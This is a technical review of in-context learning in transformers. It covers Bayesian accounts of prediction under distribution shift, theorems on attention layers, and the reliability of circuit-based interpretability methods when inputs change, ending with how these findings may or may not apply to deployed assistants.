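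Here $w_\theta$ is the posterior probability of task θ. If the tasks form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.

The proof is that, for any given prompt, the average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and Bayes' rule gives the true ones.

A network would need unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation to reach this ideal. Agarwal and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show whether any particular architecture can represent or learn the predictor. In their experiments, small transformers came close. In one task, each sequence revealed a random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, far too many to memorise, but the network's predictions for new inputs differed from the exact Bayesian ones by only 0.0008 nats on average.

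Under a shift, the formula still describes what an ideally trained network would predict, but the prediction may no longer be good, because it minimises the average loss only for tasks that follow π. Suppose half the coins in training landed heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, and a prompt shows 52 heads and 48 tails from a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.2 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The odds are therefore 4⁴, or 256 to 1, and the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of about 0.80. A predictor whose prior covers all coins equally gives 53/102, or about 0.52. Longer prompts don't help the first predictor, because the difference between the numbers of heads and tails tends to grow.

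In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers with each of these two priors. On coins with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, the total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the network with the narrow prior than for the other network. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so the networks had learned their priors accurately.

The researchers then tested whether the Bayesian formula also predicts how networks fail on sources outside the training family. Each token stood for a pair of symbols, with eight options for each symbol. The two symbols followed separate random chains, and a fixed table linked the 64 pairs to 64 tokens. After training, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the tokens. When decoded with the old table, the two symbols were no longer independent, but a predictor whose prior allows only separate chains can't make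 use of the link between them. Its extra loss per token should approach

$$\underbrace{H(a_{t+1}\mid a_t)+H(b_{t+1}\mid b_t)}_{\text{symbols predicted separately}}-\underbrace{H(a_{t+1},b_{t+1}\mid a_t,b_t)}_{\text{symbols predicted together}}$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the current symbols according to the old table, $a_{t+1}$ and $b_{t+1}$ are the next ones, and *H* is the entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. For one group of sources, this limit was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 bits for a two-layer transformer.

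In another test, the chains changed partway through a sequence. The Bayesian analysis predicts that replacing both chains adds 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits.

In these cases, the theory predicted how badly a network would do before anyone ran the test. That prediction required exact knowledge of the training sources, which nobody has for ordinary text. The match between predicted and measured losses also doesn't prove that the network carries out the Bayesian calculation.

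### Testing language models for Bayesian predictions

A Bayesian predictor should not learn anything from data it generates. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives heads a probability of 30% on the next toss. The model then generates 25 more tosses and predicts the one after that. Over many repetitions from the same 50 tosses, its predictions will vary, but their average should still be 30%, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin.

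Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this idea to test language models. For observations *Z*, the condition is

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for all }k\ge 1$$

The martingale property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, predicting an exchangeable sequence is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden parameter, with observations that are independent once the parameter is known. A model that violates the martingale property can't be Bayesian in this sense. If someone used it to fill in the missing outcomes of a half-finished clinical trial, its forecast for one patient could depend on the order in which it filled in the others.

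Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They compared statistics of the generated data with the range expected from a Bayesian reference model.

| Data | Observations in the prompt | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
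| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

As the prompt grew, uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 than in the Bayesian reference. With few tosses in the prompt, GPT-3.5 was overconfident. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the reference.

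Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence for this, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. They therefore concentrated on short continuations and designed their checks to allow for such errors, and still found the violations on normally distributed numbers.

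A model could also fail the test because its prior includes sequences in which order matters, such as lists of numbers, which often follow a trend in ordinary text. A model that gives trends some probability could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still change its predictions based on numbers it generated itself. The results are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian inference that ignores order, which is the right kind for independent examples, than against Bayesian inference in general. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, since a model that always gives heads a probability of 50% would pass without learning anything.

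Generated data can also reveal what a network's prior is. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use a method called predictive Monte Carlo:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as 32 coin tosses with 5 heads, and let it generate a long continuation.
2. Calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence. This is one sample of the coin's probability of heads.
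3. Repeat many times. The spread of the samples shows the network's posterior.
4. Do the same with an empty prompt to recover the prior.

In a small transformer trained on coins of every probability, both distributions closely matched the exact ones. This match is stronger evidence than a match in predictions alone, because two predictors can give the same average prediction with different posteriors. In regression, for example, one posterior may favour a single rule while another is split between two rules that average to it.

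Aswadi and colleagues also applied the method to small transformers trained on linear regression and Markov chains. The models shifted from stored tasks to a general procedure as the number of training tasks grew, and the general procedure appeared temporarily during training. Both findings match earlier studies, which had inferred them from predictions alone. The method relies on exchangeability, or on a weaker version of it for Markov chains. If a language model violates the martingale property, the samples may not correspond to any prior.

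### What training finds in one attention layer

For a single layer of linear attention, Zhang and colleagues proved which weights training reaches. They assume that inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ, that the rules are linear and noiseless with standard normal weights, and that the network sees unlimited prompts. They also assume a particular kind of starting point and infinitely small training steps. Although the problem is not convex, training then reaches a global minimum. With *N* examples in each training prompt and *M* in the test prompt, the network predicts

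$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^{\top}\Big(\Lambda+\frac{1}{N}\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\Big)$$

When the inputs are single numbers with a variance of λ in training, the matrix is just λ(1 + 2/*N*). If the variance in the test prompt is λ′ and the rule is *y* = *wx*, the average of $y_ix_i$ in a long prompt is *w*λ′. The prediction is then

$$\hat y\approx\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda\,(1+2/N)}\;w\,x_{\text{query}}$$

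The ratio of the predicted slope to the true slope should be 1. With long training prompts, the ratio is 4 if the input variance quadruples, which is why doubling the inputs made this network predict 12*x* for the rule 3*x*. According to the formula, the network also makes an error without a shift. If the training prompts had 20 examples, it predicts 2.73*x* for 3*x*, even when the test prompt is much longer and the variance is unchanged.

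Training on prompts with different variances doesn't solve the problem. In one dimension, the network predicts *a*λ′*wx*, and training can adjust only the number *a*. For long prompts, the average squared error is proportional to $\mathbb E[\lambda(a\lambda-1)^2]$, which is smallest at

$$a=\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}$$

If variances of 1 and 4 are equally common, *a* is 17/65, or about 0.26. For the rule 3*x*, the network predicts 0.78*x* when the variance is 1 and 3.14*x* when it is 4. High-variance prompts produce larger errors, so they have more influence on *a*. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with exponentially distributed variances, the average prediction is a third of the right answer. The architecture causes this limit, not the data, because no single value of *a* gives correct predictions for two different variances.

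The theorem gives a stronger guarantee for task shift. If the inputs keep their training distribution and the training and test prompts are long, the network does about as well as the best linear predictor for the new task, even if the task is not linear. The best linear predictor can still be very poor. If the examples follow *y* = *x*², positive and negative inputs cancel in the average of *y*·*x*, so the network predicts zero for every query, as does the best straight line through the origin.

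A shifted query doesn't make the prediction less accurate in a long prompt, because the average over the examples doesn't depend on the query. It can in a short prompt. For example, the prediction is zero if the query is at right angles to all the example inputs.

This network's strengths and weaknesses do not carry over directly to standard transformers. Its predictions are exactly proportional to the targets, so larger targets do not increase its relative error. Standard transformers failed badly when their targets grew, but they handled covariate shift better. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on inputs with a fixed covariance. These networks still did well on prompts with varied covariances if the variance was not too large, but failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Training on varied covariances helped, though the networks still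 did worse than least squares at a factor of 9.

### Softmax attention and rotated inputs

Standard transformers use softmax attention, which is harder to analyse. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single softmax attention layer with one head. Every training input is one of *K* unit vectors at right angles to each other. The rules are random linear functions, and each vector appears equally often in a prompt.

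With these inputs, the output for one vector contains no information about the output for another. The network can answer only by finding earlier examples with the same input and copying their output. The task is therefore closer to the lookup that induction heads perform, although it looks like regression.

At test time, the inputs come from a different set of *K* perpendicular vectors, $u_1,\ldots,u_K$. Deng and colleagues derive the score that decides how much attention the query $u_k$ gives to an example with input $u_j$. In slightly simplified notation, it is

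$$s_{jk}=c\,\big(u_j^{\top}VV^{\top}u_k-(u_j\cdot\bar v)(u_k\cdot\bar v)\big),\qquad \bar v=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}v_i$$

Here *V* contains the training vectors $v_i$ as columns, and *c* is a constant that grows as the training error shrinks. If the new vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, every score $s_{jk}$ is zero. Attention is proportional to $e^{s_{jk}}$, so the network then attends equally to all examples, which Deng and colleagues equate with random guessing.

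Problems can also arise when the new inputs lie in the same space as the old ones. Suppose the training inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), *c* is 5, and the new inputs are those vectors rotated by 45 degrees.

| Query | Score of the matching input | Score of the other input | Attention on the matching input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from training | 2.5 | −2.5 | 99% |
| (0.71, −0.71), new | 5 | 0 | 99% |
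| (0.71, 0.71), new | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The network handles one new input as well as those in training, but answers the other with an average of two unrelated outputs. The second input points along $\bar v$, which has the same inner product with every training vector. A score component along $\bar v$ would raise all the scores equally and leave the attention unchanged, so developing one would not reduce the training loss. The average accuracy on rotated inputs would not show this difference between the two inputs. For slight rotations within the training space, Deng and colleagues prove that the error stays of the same order as in training.

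Doubling the training inputs ruins the linear layer's predictions but would be harmless here. By the same scoring rule, it multiplies every score by four, so attention concentrates even more on the matching examples, and the network copies outputs that are already correct. Two one-layer networks can therefore react in opposite ways to the same covariate shift.

### Limits on the damage

Other theorems bound the error without describing the weights, and they usually measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. If the training rules are split evenly between slopes of 2 and 3, and the new rules evenly between 3 and 4, the distance is 1. It is also 1 if only 1% of the rules change and their slopes rise by 100, so a small distance doesn't rule out rare but extreme tasks.

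*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to collections of tasks. Each task is a distribution of input-output pairs, so a covariate shift also counts as a change of task. The paper defines a distance between two tasks and uses it to measure how far the training collection must be moved to match the new one. Its bound on excess error, meaning error above that of the best available predictor, includes a term that depends on the amount of training data and the number of examples in the prompt. A task shift adds a term controlled by the distance between the two collections.

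The basic argument for such bounds is simple. If a predictor's expected error *R* changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between tasks, then for training tasks from ℙ and new tasks from ℚ,

$$\big|R_{\mathbb Q}-R_{\mathbb P}\big|\le L\cdot W(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q)$$

where *W* is the distance. This guarantees robustness only if *L* is known and small. The theorem in *A Unified Framework* also assumes that inputs and outputs are bounded, that the examples are independent, and that the network has no position encoding, so their order can't matter.

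Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider the worst distribution of rules within a given distance *r* of the expected one. The inputs stay the same, so their theorem covers changes in the rules' weights but not covariate shift. For a single layer of linear attention with heads of dimension *m*, inputs of *d* numbers and *N* examples, they give the bound

$$\text{worst-case error}\le\text{ordinary error}+C_1\,r\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{r^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

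They infer that the largest safe shift grows with the square root of the head dimension *m*, so quadrupling *m* would allow twice the shift. They also infer that the number of extra examples needed grows with *r*², although the first of the added terms doesn't shrink with more examples.

A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes the trained layer performs ridge regression, which inverts a matrix computed from the inputs in the prompt. It cites Zhang, Frei and Bartlett in support, but in their theorem the layer uses a matrix that training fixes in the weights. The two predictors nearly agree in long prompts with familiar inputs, so this error alone might not matter much for a shift in the rules. The dependence on the head dimension *m* is harder to defend, because a network that performs ridge regression makes the same predictions whatever *m* is, and the paper's lemma on the predictor's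 sensitivity does not contain *m*.

The team reports checking key derivations with the proof assistant Lean. Such a check can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises describe a trained network. In synthetic experiments with *m* between 4 and 1,024, the safe shift grew roughly as *m* to the power of 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters gave qualitative support, which the researchers claim only for models that can learn in context. These results don't confirm the theorem's explanation, because larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than head dimension.

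Even an ideal fitting procedure becomes less accurate when the query is far from the examples. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, assume that a model already knows the right family of rules and chooses the member that makes the examples most likely. The expected error then falls in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* examples, multiplied by a factor that compares the query with the examples. For a noisy rule *y* = *wx*, that factor is

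$$\frac12\cdot\frac{x_{\text{query}}^2}{\text{average of }x_i^2}$$

If the example inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their average square is 1/3. A query of 5 has a square of 25, so its expected error is 75 times that of a query whose square equals the average. The larger error comes from the limited information in the examples, not from a mismatch with training.

### How the assumptions compare with language models

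| Assumption | Results that need it | What is known of models trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks follow the training distribution | Optimality of Bayesian prediction, as in Agarwal and colleagues | Nobody can list the tasks in the training text, so nobody can check this |
| Someone can measure or limit the distance between training tasks and new ones | Bounds in *A Unified Framework* and *Bigger Is Safer* | No list of training tasks exists from which to calculate it |
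| The order of the examples doesn't matter | Recovery of priors by Aswadi and colleagues; the bound in *A Unified Framework* | Shen and colleagues found that order affects LLaMA-7B, and several models failed the tests of Falck and colleagues |
| Training reaches the lowest possible loss | Optimality of Bayesian prediction; the predictor of Zhang and colleagues | Data and capacity are finite, and the distance from the ideal is unknown |
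| The network has one attention layer and no feedforward layers | Zhang and colleagues; Deng and colleagues; *Bigger Is Safer* | Language models have many layers of both kinds, and even GPT-2-style networks reacted differently to shifts |
| Inputs are normally distributed or perpendicular | Zhang and colleagues; Deng and colleagues | Models learn their own token vectors, which need not have either property |
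| Training consists only of predicting answers or the next token | All the results on trained networks | Assistants also go through post-training, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin tosses |

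## How a procedure is identified, and whether the finding carries over to new inputs

Theorems describe networks whose design and training the theorist has specified. For an existing language model, researchers have to work out the procedure by experiment. They compare the model's outputs with those of candidate algorithms, find the components that affect the output, propose a circuit, and test it on inputs where the candidates disagree.

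### The steps in one example

In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The prompt contains no worked examples, but the model has to use names from it, and the circuit that does this includes induction heads.

More than one algorithm would produce this output. The model could choose the name that occurs only once, or the name of the person who isn't giving the drink.

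Ablation and patching show which components the answer depends on. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kevin Wang and colleagues used such methods in 2023. Wang's team found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer attention away from it, and heads that copy the remaining name to the output. Ablating a head shows that it matters on the prompts tested, but not what information it carries.

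A circuit is a stronger claim, namely that certain components and connections are enough to produce the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes two checks. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's output, and a common test of completeness removes the circuit and measures how much the output changes. In the name task, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages and calculate

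$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{(\text{score of Mary}-\text{score of John})_{\text{circuit}}}{(\text{score of Mary}-\text{score of John})_{\text{model}}}$$

The circuit has 26 heads and 110 connections. Its faithfulness is 0.895, where 1 is a perfect match. Its proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. Adding "Mary was happy" makes both names occur twice, and adding another sentence makes "Mary" occur three times. The table gives the margin by which the model and the circuit score "Mary" above the other name.

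| Prompt | Model's margin | Original circuit's margin | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. The test replaced connections outside the circuit with averages, which left the second "John" as the only repeated name that could reach the detecting heads, so the circuit always suppressed "John". In the full model, the second "Mary" reaches those heads too.

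When the team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the repeated "Mary". The model was therefore using the same components without following the simple algorithm. The team could not have seen this with the original prompts, because those repeat only "John".

### Several circuits can fit the same prompts

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to test every circuit within a set range. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each in terms of logic gates. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms. Both could be mapped onto the network, in 159 ways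 altogether, and it responded to every intervention as the algorithms predicted.

These numbers make the explanations seem to disagree about the procedure more than they do, because the same algorithm counts as a different explanation when it is placed in different units. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so the candidate explanations are hard to tell apart. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

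Pretrained language models show a milder version of the problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that need two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons (single units in the feedforward layers) and replaced their values with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, "Simba". This made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

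He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Finding one sufficient subset therefore doesn't show that the model depends on that subset alone.

The choice of method adds further variation. Mahale (2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*) searched for the name circuit in GPT-2 using 15,840 combinations of settings from published methods. About half yielded a circuit. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in at least one circuit were in both. This figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A 10-connection circuit contained in a 1,000-connection circuit would overlap with it by only 1%. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether they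 placed the behaviour mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Circuits with different structures might still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structural differences are evidence of separate mechanisms only if each circuit is specifically needed for its own inputs, fails to transfer to other inputs, and uses representations that aren't interchangeable. The circuits examined in that paper did not meet this standard. Mahale replies that the circuits in his study differed in behavior as well as structure, with agreement barely above chance. His study covers one model and one task.

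Méloux and colleagues note that a user who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. If candidate circuits give different answers on shifted inputs, comparing those answers with the model's can help to choose between them.

### Compensation after an ablation

When researchers remove a component, later components may make up for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two changes in the score of the correct token:

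$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

The direct effect is what a head itself adds to the score. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% came from the final normalisation, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream and normalisation then scales up whatever remains.

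The name task shows how misleading this can be. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name-copying heads changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

A backup head that has no effect in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

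Not everyone accepts that backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already opposing the removed signal. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the signal in one or two important neurons by degrees. Let λ be the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no difference between true and false. The contribution of a later component *r* then follows a straight line:

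$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is removed. In an ablation it would look like a backup, although its response to the signal never changed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In the name task, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the same law, so other mechanisms may also be involved. *Copy Suppression* (2023) similarly attributes 39% of self-repair in that task to two heads that normally suppress names.

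A small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant under either explanation. A shifted prompt might also weaken the main components much as an ablation does, and the model could then keep working even though its known circuit has failed.

### Values the network never produces

Setting a component to zero can damage a model simply because zero is an abnormal value. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's margin over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions, so the finding seemed to carry over.

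But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about the particular city. Neurons can therefore have an effect that carries over to new inputs without being part of the procedure that picks the answer.

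Patching in values from real prompts can also put a network in an unnatural state, if the patch combines them in an unnatural way. Suppose a network's natural states are the points within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside, but combining their nonzero coordinates gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside, about 1.27 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching single coordinates will eventually produce such states in a setting of this kind, and reports that such states are common in practice.

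An unnatural state may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed this for patches to selected directions, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also replied that an explanation based on such a pathway can still help predict and control the model. That defence is weaker when inputs shift, because a patch that steers the model through an unused pathway is weak evidence of what the model will do without the patch.

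### When the prompt changes

All 26 heads in the name task were reused, but other circuits transfer less well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one variant of a task and tested them on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first entity in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity. Circuits transferred successfully to other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

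The overlap between the circuits' connections would hardly have predicted these failures, since its median was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Even a head that two circuits share may function differently in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports heads in Gemma-2 2B that belong to the circuits for two similar templates but respond to nearly unrelated signals in them.

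Results are mixed on whether circuits for subject-verb agreement carry over to new inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different templates trigger different circuits in GPT-2, and concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are endless possible templates. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), an agreement circuit carried over to other templates, new words and most changes to the sentence, but not when an adverb was added before the verb.

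Low overlap between circuits also needs a baseline, since two samples of the same prompts can yield different circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for models that rate text. In one case, the circuits from before and after the instruction was reworded overlapped by 74.9%, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did.

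A description of a model's procedure can fail on new inputs even if the model keeps using the same circuit. For *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal vectors. The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar inputs than on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

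*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how a simplified version of a model can look complete when it isn't. In a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two directions of greatest variation in its representations preserved the easy feature perfectly. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions. If familiar prompts need only the easy feature, testing on them won't reveal that the hard one is missing.

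### Different procedures within one answer

A model may use more than one procedure to produce a single answer. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on interleaved sequences of points. Each sequence follows its own rule, a fixed rotation or reflection in five dimensions. A label marks where each sequence starts or resumes, and labels are reassigned in every prompt.

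When a sequence resumes, the network can predict its next point only by using the label. After that point has appeared, the network could instead compare it with the earlier sequences to work out which one it continues. The researchers separated these possibilities by changing the prompts:

- They replaced the label with that of another sequence. The error on the first point rose sharply, but later predictions barely changed.
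- They arranged for all the sequences to reach the same point on resuming, so that only the label could identify the rule. The network still predicted this point, but its error on the next one was near 1, compared with about 0.01 normally.
- They used a label that had not appeared before. Late in training, this also disrupted later predictions, so the network does not ignore the label entirely after the first point.

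The team then searched for the smallest circuit that could make each prediction in a prompt with five sequences.

| Network | Connections | Error on first point | Error on second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for first point | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for second point | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits shared no connections. This alone would be modest evidence, because a search for very small circuits may find only one of several that work. The search also used only one arrangement of sequences and a network from an earlier training run. The altered prompts are stronger evidence, because the two explanations predicted different errors on them.

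Daniels and colleagues looked for a similar split in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, by testing English-to-Spanish translation in versions saved during training. With the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:", accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 steps, while accuracy on the second was higher and improved more gradually. Replacing the labels with the names of the languages closed the gap, so the model could already start a translation but struggled to infer from the examples that it should. The results suggest that tests of a single answer token, common in work on function vectors, may not describe how a model produces the rest of an answer. The experiment measured only outputs, so it doesn't show that the two tokens use different circuits.

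### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test under shift would begin by predicting how the candidate procedures' outputs will differ, before anyone runs the shifted prompts. One example is the earlier question of whether a network stores the average square of its training inputs or computes the average from the prompt. If the rule is *y* = 0.5*x* and the inputs double, a network that divides by the stored value predicts 2*x*, and one that computes the divisor from the prompt predicts 0.5*x*.

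The test would also need an intervention on the shifted prompts. If the network predicts 0.5*x*, researchers could take the component that supposedly computes the divisor and replace its output with the value from a prompt with ordinary inputs. The prediction should change to 2*x*. Using the value from another prompt with doubled inputs should leave the prediction unchanged. The rule *y* = 2*x* with ordinary inputs would produce the same divisor and average of *x*·*y* as the first replacement, so that replacement is less likely to put the network in an unnatural state.

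Finally, the researchers would measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explains on the shifted prompts by running it alone and comparing its answers with the full network's, including the mistakes. A faithfulness far above 1 is as concerning as one far below it, as the name task shows. They would then remove the circuit, ablate other components as well to check for compensation, and repeat the search with different settings.

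*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) comes close to the predictive part of such a test. The researchers located a circuit on arithmetic problems written in numerals, then measured how strongly models engaged it on problems written in words. This measure predicted which problems a model would solve, and did so at least as well as classifiers trained on thousands of examples. Failure was easier to predict than success, because models that did not engage the circuit almost always failed on the problems in words, while those that engaged it sometimes failed too.

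## What is known and unknown about deployed assistants

Most experiments on in-context learning use small networks trained for the purpose, or open models that receive a bare list of examples. Deployed assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have gone through post-training. Any examples they receive are usually part of a longer text, which may begin with the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and include results from searches or other tools. Each of these differences could keep some earlier findings from applying to assistants.

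| Feature of assistants | Earlier finding in doubt | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Function-vector heads matter most for learning from examples | Most models in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison were Pythia and GPT-2 models, which had no post-training |
| System prompt | The model builds its task vector from the examples | An instruction can specify the task before the model reaches any example |
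| Long conversations | Each example contributes almost independently, with a weight set by its position | Wang and colleagues used short lists, not examples scattered through other text |
| Tool outputs | Heads favour the examples that identify the task most clearly | The clearest examples might come from a web page that the assistant should not obey |
| Written reasoning | Gemma 2 mostly fails at "add 2 if the digits carry" | The test required an immediate answer, whereas an assistant can write out the carry first |
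| Closed weights | Circuits found in open models | Outsiders can't patch or ablate a closed model to check for the same circuit |

Written reasoning matters because a single pass through the network allows only as many successive steps as there are layers. Once an assistant has written down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. A model may therefore easily solve a task in writing that it can't solve in one pass. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness, however, since de Wynter found that accuracy fell faster under a shift in inputs when models wrote out their steps.

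Deployed assistants may even differ in basic architecture from the models researchers have studied. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses looped transformers. A looped transformer passes the residual stream through some of its layers more than once, so a single head could carry out two successive steps of a circuit. This design might also suit step-by-step fitting, since von Oswald and colleagues' network that reused the same weights in each layer closely matched a variant of gradient descent. But that network was tiny and provides little evidence of how a looped language model learns from a prompt.

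### Instructions and examples after post-training

A user can ask for capital cities by giving examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago", or by writing "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the two kinds of prompt produce the same internal representation. It uses 50 simple tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection and compares base and post-trained versions of several open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

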